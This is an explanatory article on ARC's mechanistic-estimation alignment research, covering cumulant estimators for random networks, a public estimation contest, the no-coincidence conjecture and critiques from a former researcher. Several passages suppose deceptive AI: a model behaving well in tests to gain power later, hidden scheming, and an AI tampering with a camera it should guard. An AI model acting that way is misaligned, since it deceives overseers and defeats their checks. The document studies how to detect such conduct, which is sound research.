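For halfspaces and logical formulas, ARC's methods match or beat sampling, apart from factors that grow only logarithmically. They do less well on the job assignments. ARC has generally succeeded when the random functions are highly symmetric. In 2025 it had no general solution for halfspaces whose directions favor some parts of space over others, or whose directions were chosen by a learning algorithm.

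### Wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues did the same for neural networks with several layers. Each network has n neurons per layer and weights drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 2/n, a common way to initialize a network before training. The inputs are also drawn from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output without running the network.

The estimator uses the weights of one particular network, whereas most theory about wide random networks averages over all possible weights for a fixed input. That average would be useless here. When the weights are random, each output is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average over all networks is 0, but a particular network's average output over inputs can be quite different from 0.

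Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the n inputs by its weights and adds the results. The sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance equal to the sum of the squared weights, or about 2. The network then replaces negative values with zero, which raises the mean to √(variance/2π), or about 0.56. The values that enter the next layer no longer follow a bell curve, so the estimator describes their distribution by its cumulants up to some order K. It computes the new cumulants at each layer and returns the first cumulant, the mean, at the end.

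Christiano and colleagues had described cumulant propagation in 2022, but the earlier form would not have passed the new test. The reason is visible in a formula for how covariances change when the network replaces negative values with zero. If two values follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ, their new covariance is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

For two different neurons in a layer of width 256, ρ is typically around 1/16, and keeping only the first term loses about 2% of the covariance. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ = 1, and the same approximation loses about 27%. This error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

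Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate method for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. For K = 2, they calculate each neuron's variance exactly from the bell curve and use the shortened formula only for pairs of different neurons. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. With these two changes, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ instead of staying about the same at every width. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers found the necessary details only because their goal was to beat sampling.

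Using higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 different second-order cumulants, 2.8 million third-order ones and 183 million fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found they could store the highest-order cumulants as combinations of smaller tables without changing the estimate. This reduces the running time by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in a layer.

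Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the resulting algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²), if the required error is small enough. Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), because each run involves about n² multiplications per layer. At large enough widths, the algorithm is therefore faster than sampling, by a factor that grows with the width. The proofs cover networks that apply a polynomial to each neuron's value, and Wu and colleagues believe they can extend the proofs to other functions.

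A theorem about very wide networks doesn't establish whether a width of 256 is enough, so the researchers ran experiments. They tested widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. They used about 17 billion samples per network to determine the correct answers, and measured computation by counting additions and multiplications.

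At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions needed about a thousandth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With 4 hidden layers, they needed between a tenth and a hundredth. With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Increasing K could also make the estimates worse in narrow networks. Spreading the sample points more evenly than random ones improved sampling by a factor of up to 10, much less than the gain from cumulants at the smaller depths.

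The failures all come from networks being too deep for their width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. For K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight, and doubling the width would divide it by eight. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or in a network of fixed width as the required error approaches zero.

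The advantage is also in the amount of arithmetic rather than the running time. ARC acknowledges that sampling is often faster in practice, because the algorithm performs many small operations that computers handle inefficiently and the researchers made no serious attempt to speed them up.

### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues then tested the application that interests ARC most, estimating the probability of an unusual event. They changed the last step in networks of width 256 so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding 3. They gave their estimator about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

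Sampling becomes unreliable below a probability of about 1 in 5,695. If the true probability is a tenth of that, sampling finds no cases about nine times out of ten and returns 0. The rest of the time, it finds at least one case and returns an estimate at least ten times too high. Its root-mean-square error is over 300% of the true value, while always guessing zero would give an error of only 100%.

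The estimator's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than the point where sampling breaks down, or about two in a million. The estimator still beat all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. A judge could therefore learn something about an event that had not happened in any run, although this test used random networks and an event with no meaning.

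In earlier ARC work on rare outputs, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small language models with exactly specified distributions of inputs in 2024. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular rare token, a word or part of a word, as the most likely continuation. One method was importance sampling, which deliberately draws more inputs that lead to the rare token and gives each less weight. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it to the rare case. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling worked better. But importance sampling requires first finding inputs that produce the rare output, which may be impossible if a model misbehaves only in response to an unknown trigger.

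### The estimation challenge

Soon after Wu and colleagues published their results on wide random networks, ARC announced a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, to improve on their estimates. ARC was very confident that better methods existed, particularly for deep networks. It also wanted to see how far people could get by having language models work on a problem with a clear numerical goal. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

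Each entry is a program that reads a network's weights and estimates the average value of every neuron. According to AIcrowd, the ranking depends only on the estimates for the last layer. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program uses. Programs that use very little compute are scored as if they had used a set minimum share. Above that minimum, plain sampling gets about the same score however much of the budget it uses, because halving the number of runs doubles the error and halves the share.

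The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with 8 layers. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers on 18 June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

ARC's expectation proved wrong in this phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) compared the published entries with help from a language model. Plain sampling scored about 65, in units of 10⁻⁸, while several of the best published entries scored between 9 and 12 by running the network on carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. At least four teams used the same set of 66,048 inputs, spread very evenly over a sphere in 256 dimensions.

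By ARC's standards, such an entry is not mechanistic, even though it involves little or no randomness, because it still runs the network on some inputs and assumes that the others behave similarly. One participant proved that, in an idealized model of these networks, no other fixed set of the same number of points with nonnegative weights can reduce the error by more than about 0.02%.

Team Puffi entered both kinds of method, and mechanistic reasoning was useful in their case as a supplement to sampling. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic estimator based on cumulant propagation that scored about 165, much worse than plain sampling. *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* presents their other entry, which scored 9.1, as a combination of methods. This entry runs the network on evenly spread inputs and corrects the result using an analytical estimate for an earlier layer.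 According to jamesrahenry, the correction reduced the final error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

Two entries at the top of the table had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and both entries disappeared from it when AIcrowd recalculated the public scores. The entry that then moved into first place scored 1.8, but its author had not published the method.

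Much of the result depended on the networks' width and depth. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytical estimator with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, giving both the same amount of computation. At width 64, sampling was already ahead at 24 layers, but at width 1,024 the analytical estimator stayed ahead until at least 48 layers. The Phase 1 networks had almost exactly the width and depth at which the two methods tie.

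AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to help methods based on cumulants. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs, but the new shape changed the outcome. On 10 September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a program using no sampling had scored 0.54 and ranked around tenth. Plain sampling scored about 120 on the same networks, more than 200 times worse. In Phase 1, evenly spread inputs had improved on plain sampling by a factor of about seven, and a similar gain in Phase 2 would still have left sampling far behind.

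The program tracks cumulants up to the third order, as Wu and colleagues do. Their version would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation, so 504aldo first had to find a way to do nearly the same calculation with less. 504aldo then halved the error by adding information about fourth-order cumulants, which took almost no extra computation. The program estimates an important part of these cumulants by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer. The numbers come from fitting eight of the public networks, and it is not clear why this works. Claude wrote the code under 504aldo's direction.

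A method with fitted numbers is less useful to ARC than one ARC can derive. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is most interested in mechanistic methods, and less in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code from language models. The fitted numbers in 504aldo's program mainly refine a calculation that already had a theoretical basis, so the program is still good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat random sampling on networks of this shape.

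The leaders on the public table at the time had slightly lower errors and used only about 15% of the budget, compared with 25% for 504aldo's entry. 504aldo did not know how the leaders did it. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd awards the score prizes after running each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen, so it isn't possible to tell from the public scores which programs won or whether the winners were mechanistic.

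### From random networks to trained ones

A chess network with random weights has learned nothing about chess, so it has no heuristic for a judge to check and no structure that an estimator would need explained. The results on random networks therefore test how well an estimator handles the presumption of independence and its corrections, but not whether anyone can explain what a network has learned.

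Wu and colleagues showed that an analytical method can beat random sampling for at least one class of networks, even with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons that interact in irregular ways. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

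The current method works because a wide random network adds up many unrelated contributions, which makes most high-order cumulants small. Training can make particular ones large. For example, the three coin-flip values X, Y and XY have zero pairwise covariances, even though their product is always 1. Such a strong relation is unlikely in a random network, but a trained network might use one to detect a threat to the king, and an estimator that tracks only covariances would miss it.

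In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a student network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random teacher network with 16 per layer. They used mechanistic estimates of how much the two networks differed, instead of the usual samples. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than it would have from samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stopped being random as it learned.

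## Finding the explanation inside a trained network

For a trained network, an estimator needs an explanation that identifies the relations training has created among the network's internal values. A reasonably short explanation of what the network has learned may not exist, and if it does, finding it may take far more computation than the training did. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that such explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

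### The no-coincidence conjecture

If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, most mathematicians would assume there was a reason. Gowers proposed the general principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason could be a heuristic argument, like the one for Chebyshev's bias. ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network gives far more right answers than a random one, so something about its structure should explain why.

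This claim is too informal to prove or refute. In February 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a precise version for reversible circuits. Such a circuit maps each string of bits to a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. In the conjecture, the strings have 3n bits, and a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

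A circuit that shuffled strings at random would almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that it never happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, that is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. ARC's procedure for generating random circuits can produce fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have the property by chance. But some do. For example, the circuit that flips every bit clearly has property P, because it turns final zeros into final ones.

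According to the conjecture, there is a verifier V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Polynomial" here means at most some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument, so V may accept some circuits that lack the property. In ARC's example, a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance, so the probability of property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits will have the property by chance, so V has to accept when the advice includes the fact that the first n bits never change.

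If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, V would accept only circuits that have the property. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP. The exact figure of 99% matters less. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

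Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every efficient verifier either misses some circuit with property P or accepts too many random ones. A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a family of circuits with a proof that they all have the property would not refute it, because the proof could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction, unless the refutation only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

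There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure. ARC also proved a similar statement about graphs that contain far more triangles than expected by chance, but decided that graphs were too simple to be informative. Large circuits could still have structure that no short advice can express.

One commenter objected that many facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. A small program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. Hilton replied that the principle accounts for how many statements one could have picked. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance and need no explanation. Coincidences need an explanation only when they turn up much more often than this count predicts, and ARC chose property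 P so that chance would almost never produce it in any circuit. The commenter still thought the principle holds only for the kinds of questions that appeal to mathematicians.

The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case for ARC. It states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) that its researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi found it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on this.

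### Random neural networks as a baseline

A version of the conjecture for neural networks needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a strange pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence. ARC had this problem with ordinary circuits when it first considered the property of always outputting 1, because many deep random circuits give the same output for every input.

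Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which wide random networks are suitable. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the simple function that a network applies to each value between layers. Suppose that a neuron's values on two different inputs are uncorrelated across random choices of the weights. One layer later, the correlation is

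E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²],

where z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This is zero only if σ averages to zero over the bell curve.

ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, fails this test. A correlation of 0 becomes 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. In a very deep network it approaches 1, so the network responds to all inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting ReLU's average, about 0.40, solves the problem. A correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually approaches 0. The S-shaped function tanh works without a shift because it is symmetric around zero.

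Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n neurons per layer and n outputs. The rare property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, though, the property is too common. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and if the network behaves randomly, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative. About 37% of random networks would have the property by luck, and the verifier would have to accept them all, but it is allowed to accept at most 1% of random networks. Using only half of the outputs would fix this, because the chance that a random network has the property would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

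Dunbar and Aaronson also acknowledge that they show only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A neural network might need exponentially many neurons per layer to make the dependence that small. Their result also covers only untrained networks. It helps define what an unexplained coincidence would look like in a neural network, but doesn't indicate whether trained networks have short explanations.

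### Building the explanation during training

An explanation could exist and still be impossible to find in practice. ARC's 2022 post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, but argued that finding an explanation might take no more compute than training the network did.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Suppose an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output takes no more parameters than that to write down. If the developers had found GPT-3 by trying weights at random, it would take them no longer to find the explanation by trying explanations at random.

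Real training improves a network through many small changes, so the argument has to work for each one. If a good explanation of the network exists before a training step, updating the explanation should require a change no larger than the one the step made to the weights. ARC thought this was plausible for a search that tries small random changes, and probably also for gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates which small changes will help.

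ARC soon found that an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbors. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity on the grid might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. Patterns that can explain a regularity include the glider, a small group of cells that moves across the grid and can link events far apart.

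ARC answered that gliders affect the statistics of a random grid only if the grid is large enough for them to appear by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to look for patterns as the simulation uses on random cells should therefore find gliders too. ARC concluded that finding an explanation might never take more computation than finding the system and running it combined. It had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that this always holds.

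In 2025, ARC turned this into a version of the matching sampling principle called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and returns the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns an explanation E(s). For every T there should be an E such that

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator G receives the weights and the explanation, and its error must satisfy

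E_c,s[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_T(s)(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c,s[Var_x[M_T(s)(c, x)]].

The time limit and the context c are the same as before, but the error is now also an average over training runs. An unlucky run may therefore produce a network for which the estimator is badly wrong.

If finding the explanation takes as long as training, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the time limit is stated in big-O notation, which allows any constant factor, so an algorithm could satisfy the principle and still multiply the total time by a hundred.

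E can follow the training as it happens because a finished network might hide its structure. If someone scrambled a network's weights the way cryptographers scramble circuits, no efficient analysis of the weights could recover the structure. ARC plans to record each piece of structure when training adds it. A judge who receives only the chess network's finished weights might be unable to recover its structure, and would then need the developer's records or an explanation the developer built during training.

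What E should write down is still unclear. One idea is to describe a new way of drawing random weights that would make the trained network look like a typical draw. An estimator that works for average networks could then work for this one too. ARC doesn't think the idea works exactly as stated. For example, a network might begin by passing its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a short description of the function's output, which a description of the original weights wouldn't provide.

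### Objections from a former ARC researcher

By the time Matolcsi left ARC, he gave its full plan a roughly 0% chance of working. He understood that his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. Most of his objections concern what an automatic search for explanations would spend its time on.

Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects these facts. By most standards, an explanation of the model's behavior would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A search that rewarded this might try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't know. The search could then need arbitrarily more compute than training did, and might run out before it reached anything related to deception. Matolcsi concluded that the search needs a way to focus on the right things, a problem ARC called capacity allocation, and that ARC had no good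 plan for solving it.

One reply compared the search to ordinary training. As gradient descent reduces a language model's errors, it also determines which facts the model memorizes and which it derives from a general rule, so nobody has to specify this. A good way of scoring explanations might have the same effect. Matolcsi answered that the search is harder because it must reliably explain any hidden scheming, even if the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either.

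ARC also considered working backward from a catastrophe detector, so that it would need to explain only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. Matolcsi thought this might make the problem easier in theory, but said ARC had no method for tracing the output back through the detector and into the model.

In 2026, an ARC researcher replied that the plan no longer needs to allocate capacity for explanations. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, each with a different limit on computation. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about a trillion parameters, built during training to account for everything the network has learned. This explanation would help answer any typical question about the network, and the estimator would work out unimportant details when it needed them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might require up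 to n more bits of advice.

This is a considerable change from ARC's earlier overview, where ARC said that finding good explanations for every aspect of a model's behavior would probably be too challenging. According to the 2026 reply, the agenda now looks much more ambitious but is also easier to prove wrong. Nobody has to decide in advance which parts of a network matter, but ARC can no longer dismiss a hard-to-explain part of the network's calculations as not needing an explanation.

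Matolcsi also worried about explanations that appeal to goals. People expect to find food in a store because the employees are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. The explanation for the behavior of an AI that guards a diamond might similarly be that the AI wants the camera to show the diamond and is good at getting what it wants. This explanation would hold whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. The problem becomes harder if the AI hires people or builds another AI to help. The ARC researcher agreed and said that the plan doesn't guarantee that AI systems built by another AI will be safe.

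Developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it for particular tasks, so the explanation would have to begin in the first stage, before anyone knows which behaviors will matter, and be general enough to adapt to all of them. Matolcsi found this daunting. He also asked what would happen if a company was still building on a model it had first trained years earlier, when nobody was recording an explanation. He thought ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

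Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model learns from data about the world, which no analysis of its weights can explain. ARC has mostly postponed that problem by working on networks whose tasks have exact mathematical definitions. If the search for explanations is practical, it should work for these networks first.

### Training only the last layer

The first trained network that ARC seriously tried to explain had a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the output weights. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but not a full solution.

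Wu and colleagues track low-order cumulants for random networks, but this isn't enough for trained networks, because training can produce output weights that make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the value just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the network's inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of each degree form a table. With 100 inputs, the degree-3 table has 100 × 100 × 100 entries, or a million.

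These tables are the explanation, and they all fit within the permitted length as long as there are fewer samples to match than hidden neurons. In this example, the hidden layer would need on the order of a million neurons. ARC believes an algorithm can learn the tables alongside gradient descent, as the "train and explain" version requires.

The estimator must then combine the tables into cumulants of the output, each of which is the sum of an infinite series. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a faster method to identify and skip negligible terms.

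ARC calls the setting fairly narrow. Most networks train all their layers, and their hidden layers are often about as wide as the input. But in this setting ARC can say what the explanation contains, how long it is and how training might produce it.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

ARC's AlgZoo collection contains much smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whose weights were all trained. They perform simple, exactly defined tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one by one and report the position of the second-largest. Explaining such a network in ARC's sense requires estimating its accuracy from its weights.

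The smallest network ARC has analyzed from this family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gives each position a score. The possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the scores follows a linear formula. In four of the wedges, the right answer always scores higher. In the other two, the formula depends on two coefficients that should be equal and agree to within 1 part in 2,048. The small mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach that accuracy.

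The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for a case-by-case check to count as an adequate explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries to handle similar regions together, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The researchers also learned from analyzing each network how to set its weights by hand to make it more accurate.

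The researchers have not been able to fully explain a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They know roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another records how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. Others leave out one position and calculate the largest of the remaining numbers. The result is the second-largest number if the omitted position held the largest, and otherwise it is still the largest.

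The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many more strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade version. Their descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and they had no way to calculate how the errors add up. They therefore had no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

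ARC has made this network a public challenge. A method has to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation, and has to keep doing so when someone adds random noise to the weights. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so sampling 10,000 runs takes about 29 million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. That many runs typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling by reasoning from the weights, for this network or most of the larger ones in AlgZoo.

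GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as the network in the challenge, and Christiano wants to explain models with trillions. If ARC is right that explanations can grow alongside networks during training, this difference in size matters less than it seems, because a larger training budget would also allow a longer search. ARC regards its manual analysis of AlgZoo as a warm-up for such an automatic method, so the failure at 432 parameters doesn't show that the method is impossible. But it does mean nobody can yet say what the method should produce, even for a network this small. Matolcsi said he would be surprised if a single method explained several small networks with different tasks, and that this would give him hope for more realistic cases. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

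## Judgments that rest on facts learned from data

Whether an AlgZoo network finds the second-largest number is a purely mathematical question, because both the network and the task have exact definitions. A doctor's hunch about a patient, by contrast, rests on patterns of illness that no definition implies, and a network trained on medical records learns the same kind of patterns. ARC calls them empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The only reason for this in the weights is that the two words usually came together in the training text, which they did because of American history.

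Empirical regularities also occur in systems with exact rules. ARC's example is the value of a queen relative to a pawn. Nobody can derive this from the rules of chess in practice, so a chess network has to learn it by matching an average over many games. The best explanation for some of the network's weights may be that they match this average.

### What the weights imply and what only records show

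Suppose a small network reads two facts about each patient, whether there is a fever and whether the lungs crackle, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It calculates 2 × fever + 2 × crackle − 3 and warns of pneumonia if the result is positive. A judge wants to know how often the network is wrong. With invented figures, the estimate goes as follows:

| Step | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| When the network warns | Only if both signs are present | Deduced from the weights |
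| Patients with a fever, and with crackling lungs | 20% and 10% | Data |
| First guess for patients with both | 2% | Deduced by presuming independence |
| Actual share with both | 5% | Data |
| Share of those who have pneumonia | 60% | Data |
| False alarms | 5% × 40% = 2% of all patients | Deduced |
| All patients with pneumonia | 4% | Data |
| Missed cases | 4% − 3% = 1% of all patients | Deduced |
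| Total errors | 3% of all patients | Deduced |

A heuristic argument can supply the deduced steps but not the 60% figure, on which the value of a warning depends. It also can't explain the weights of 2, 2 and −3 beyond the fact that they fit the records.

In June 2026 ARC proposed that researchers learn about the world from samples but analyze the model only through its structure. Training has shaped the model's weights to make it look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nobody has shaped nature that way, so ARC thinks sampling it is safe unless someone has tampered with the data. *Returning to ARC* lists the same separation among ARC's most ambitious goals.

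In ARC's simplest example, measurements follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from the measurements and then deduce the network's average output from the curve. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network raises an alarm whenever a measurement exceeds 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. With measurements from 100 patients, counting the alarms typically gives an error of about 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the mean first reduces the error to about 0.5 points. Counting alarms would require about 760 patients to match that accuracy.

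The gain depends on knowing the shape of the curve. If extreme measurements are more common than a bell curve implies, the deduced figure will stay too low however many patients there are. ARC accepts that the method needs an assumption of this kind about where the data come from. It expects to beat sampling in far more complicated cases, which it now regards as a series of bounded technical questions, but says it has spent very little time on them.

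### The exchange between Matolcsi and ARC

While at ARC, Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often shelved their hardest questions until someone had solved the problem of empirical regularities.

Any explanation has to take some facts as given, and an obvious candidate is that "Obama" follows "Barack". But someone could also take it as given that a model behaves well in tests when asked to, since this is also a pattern in its training. They would then miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Telling these cases apart is part of the capacity allocation problem, which ARC had not solved when Matolcsi left.

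Models also depend on things outside themselves. A model that solves problems by writing code succeeds partly because the software that runs the code works, and a model that searches the web depends on what the web contains. ARC answered that the explanation needs to include only as much information about these things as the model contains. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with the aim of explaining the model's actual success rate, which depends on the world and not on how the model represents it.

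ARC plans to build the explanation during training, so if a model learned that some chemical improves refrigerators but ruins the ozone layer, the estimator would have that information too, even if no person did.

When Matolcsi published his criticisms in 2025, an ARC researcher replied that the objection about empirical regularities was among those that worried him most. But he said that ARC was pursuing a more limited goal for now, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would require dealing with empirical regularities, unless ARC was content to explain, one by one, networks that perform algorithmic tasks. He asked for an example of a useful goal that avoided the problem.

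After discussing the problem with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application can avoid it, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real-world data. The only possible exception they had found, which they did not consider compelling, was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. A second network could formally define realistic inputs by generating them from random numbers, but it too would have learned from real data, so someone would have to explain what it had learned.

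The researcher did not think empirical regularities posed a harder problem than those ARC already had with formal explanations. He expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of an explanation, so it seemed easier to solve the formal problems first. He now saw some value in working on both at once. His view is a guess about which of two unsolved problems is harder, and ARC's work on exactly defined tasks has not yet tested it.

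### Writing the learned patterns down

A judge might be able to read the patterns even if nobody can deduce them. Christiano proposed a way to do this, called "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

In her example, every husky in a set of labeled dog photographs happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on them may learn to label a picture "husky" when the lower half has white pixels, and it will then fail on a husky standing on grass. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new cases.

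A person who could read the snow rule would reject it. Imitative generalization makes use of this. Let D be the labeled examples and z a written set of beliefs, such as a description of what each breed looks like. The method searches for the z that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every example x in D with its label y, and both probabilities are human judgments. The first term measures how plausible a person finds the beliefs before seeing the data. The second measures how well a person who accepted them would have predicted the labels.

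Suppose a person gives a probability of 1 in 100 to the belief that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and 1 in 100,000 to the snow rule. Both beliefs predict the labels equally well, so the first remains 1,000 times as probable as the second. But ten photographs whose labels were each twice as probable under the snow rule would cancel that advantage.

People then use the winning z to label new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labels. Nobody could judge every candidate for z by hand, so other networks learn to imitate human judgments of plausibility and labels. Each network is used only on the kind of case it was trained on, and the step from photographs on snow to photographs on grass relies on human judgment.

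For the pneumonia network, z might include the claim that 60% of patients with both signs have the disease. A judge could ask a doctor whether that is plausible and compare it with the records. This would give the judge reasons to weigh, which an estimate of the network's reliability would not.

But z has to contain everything useful that a network could learn from the data, and Barnes is unsure whether language can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently enough. A text with everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write down what a network has learned about protein folding. The chess network has the same problem, since a club player with an excellent manual still wouldn't evaluate positions as well as the network does.

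A long text is also slow to read, and it is hard to search for because gradient descent can't improve a sentence by small numerical steps. Barnes hoped that debate or a similar method could help people find the relevant parts of z, but that would again expose the judge to obfuscated arguments.

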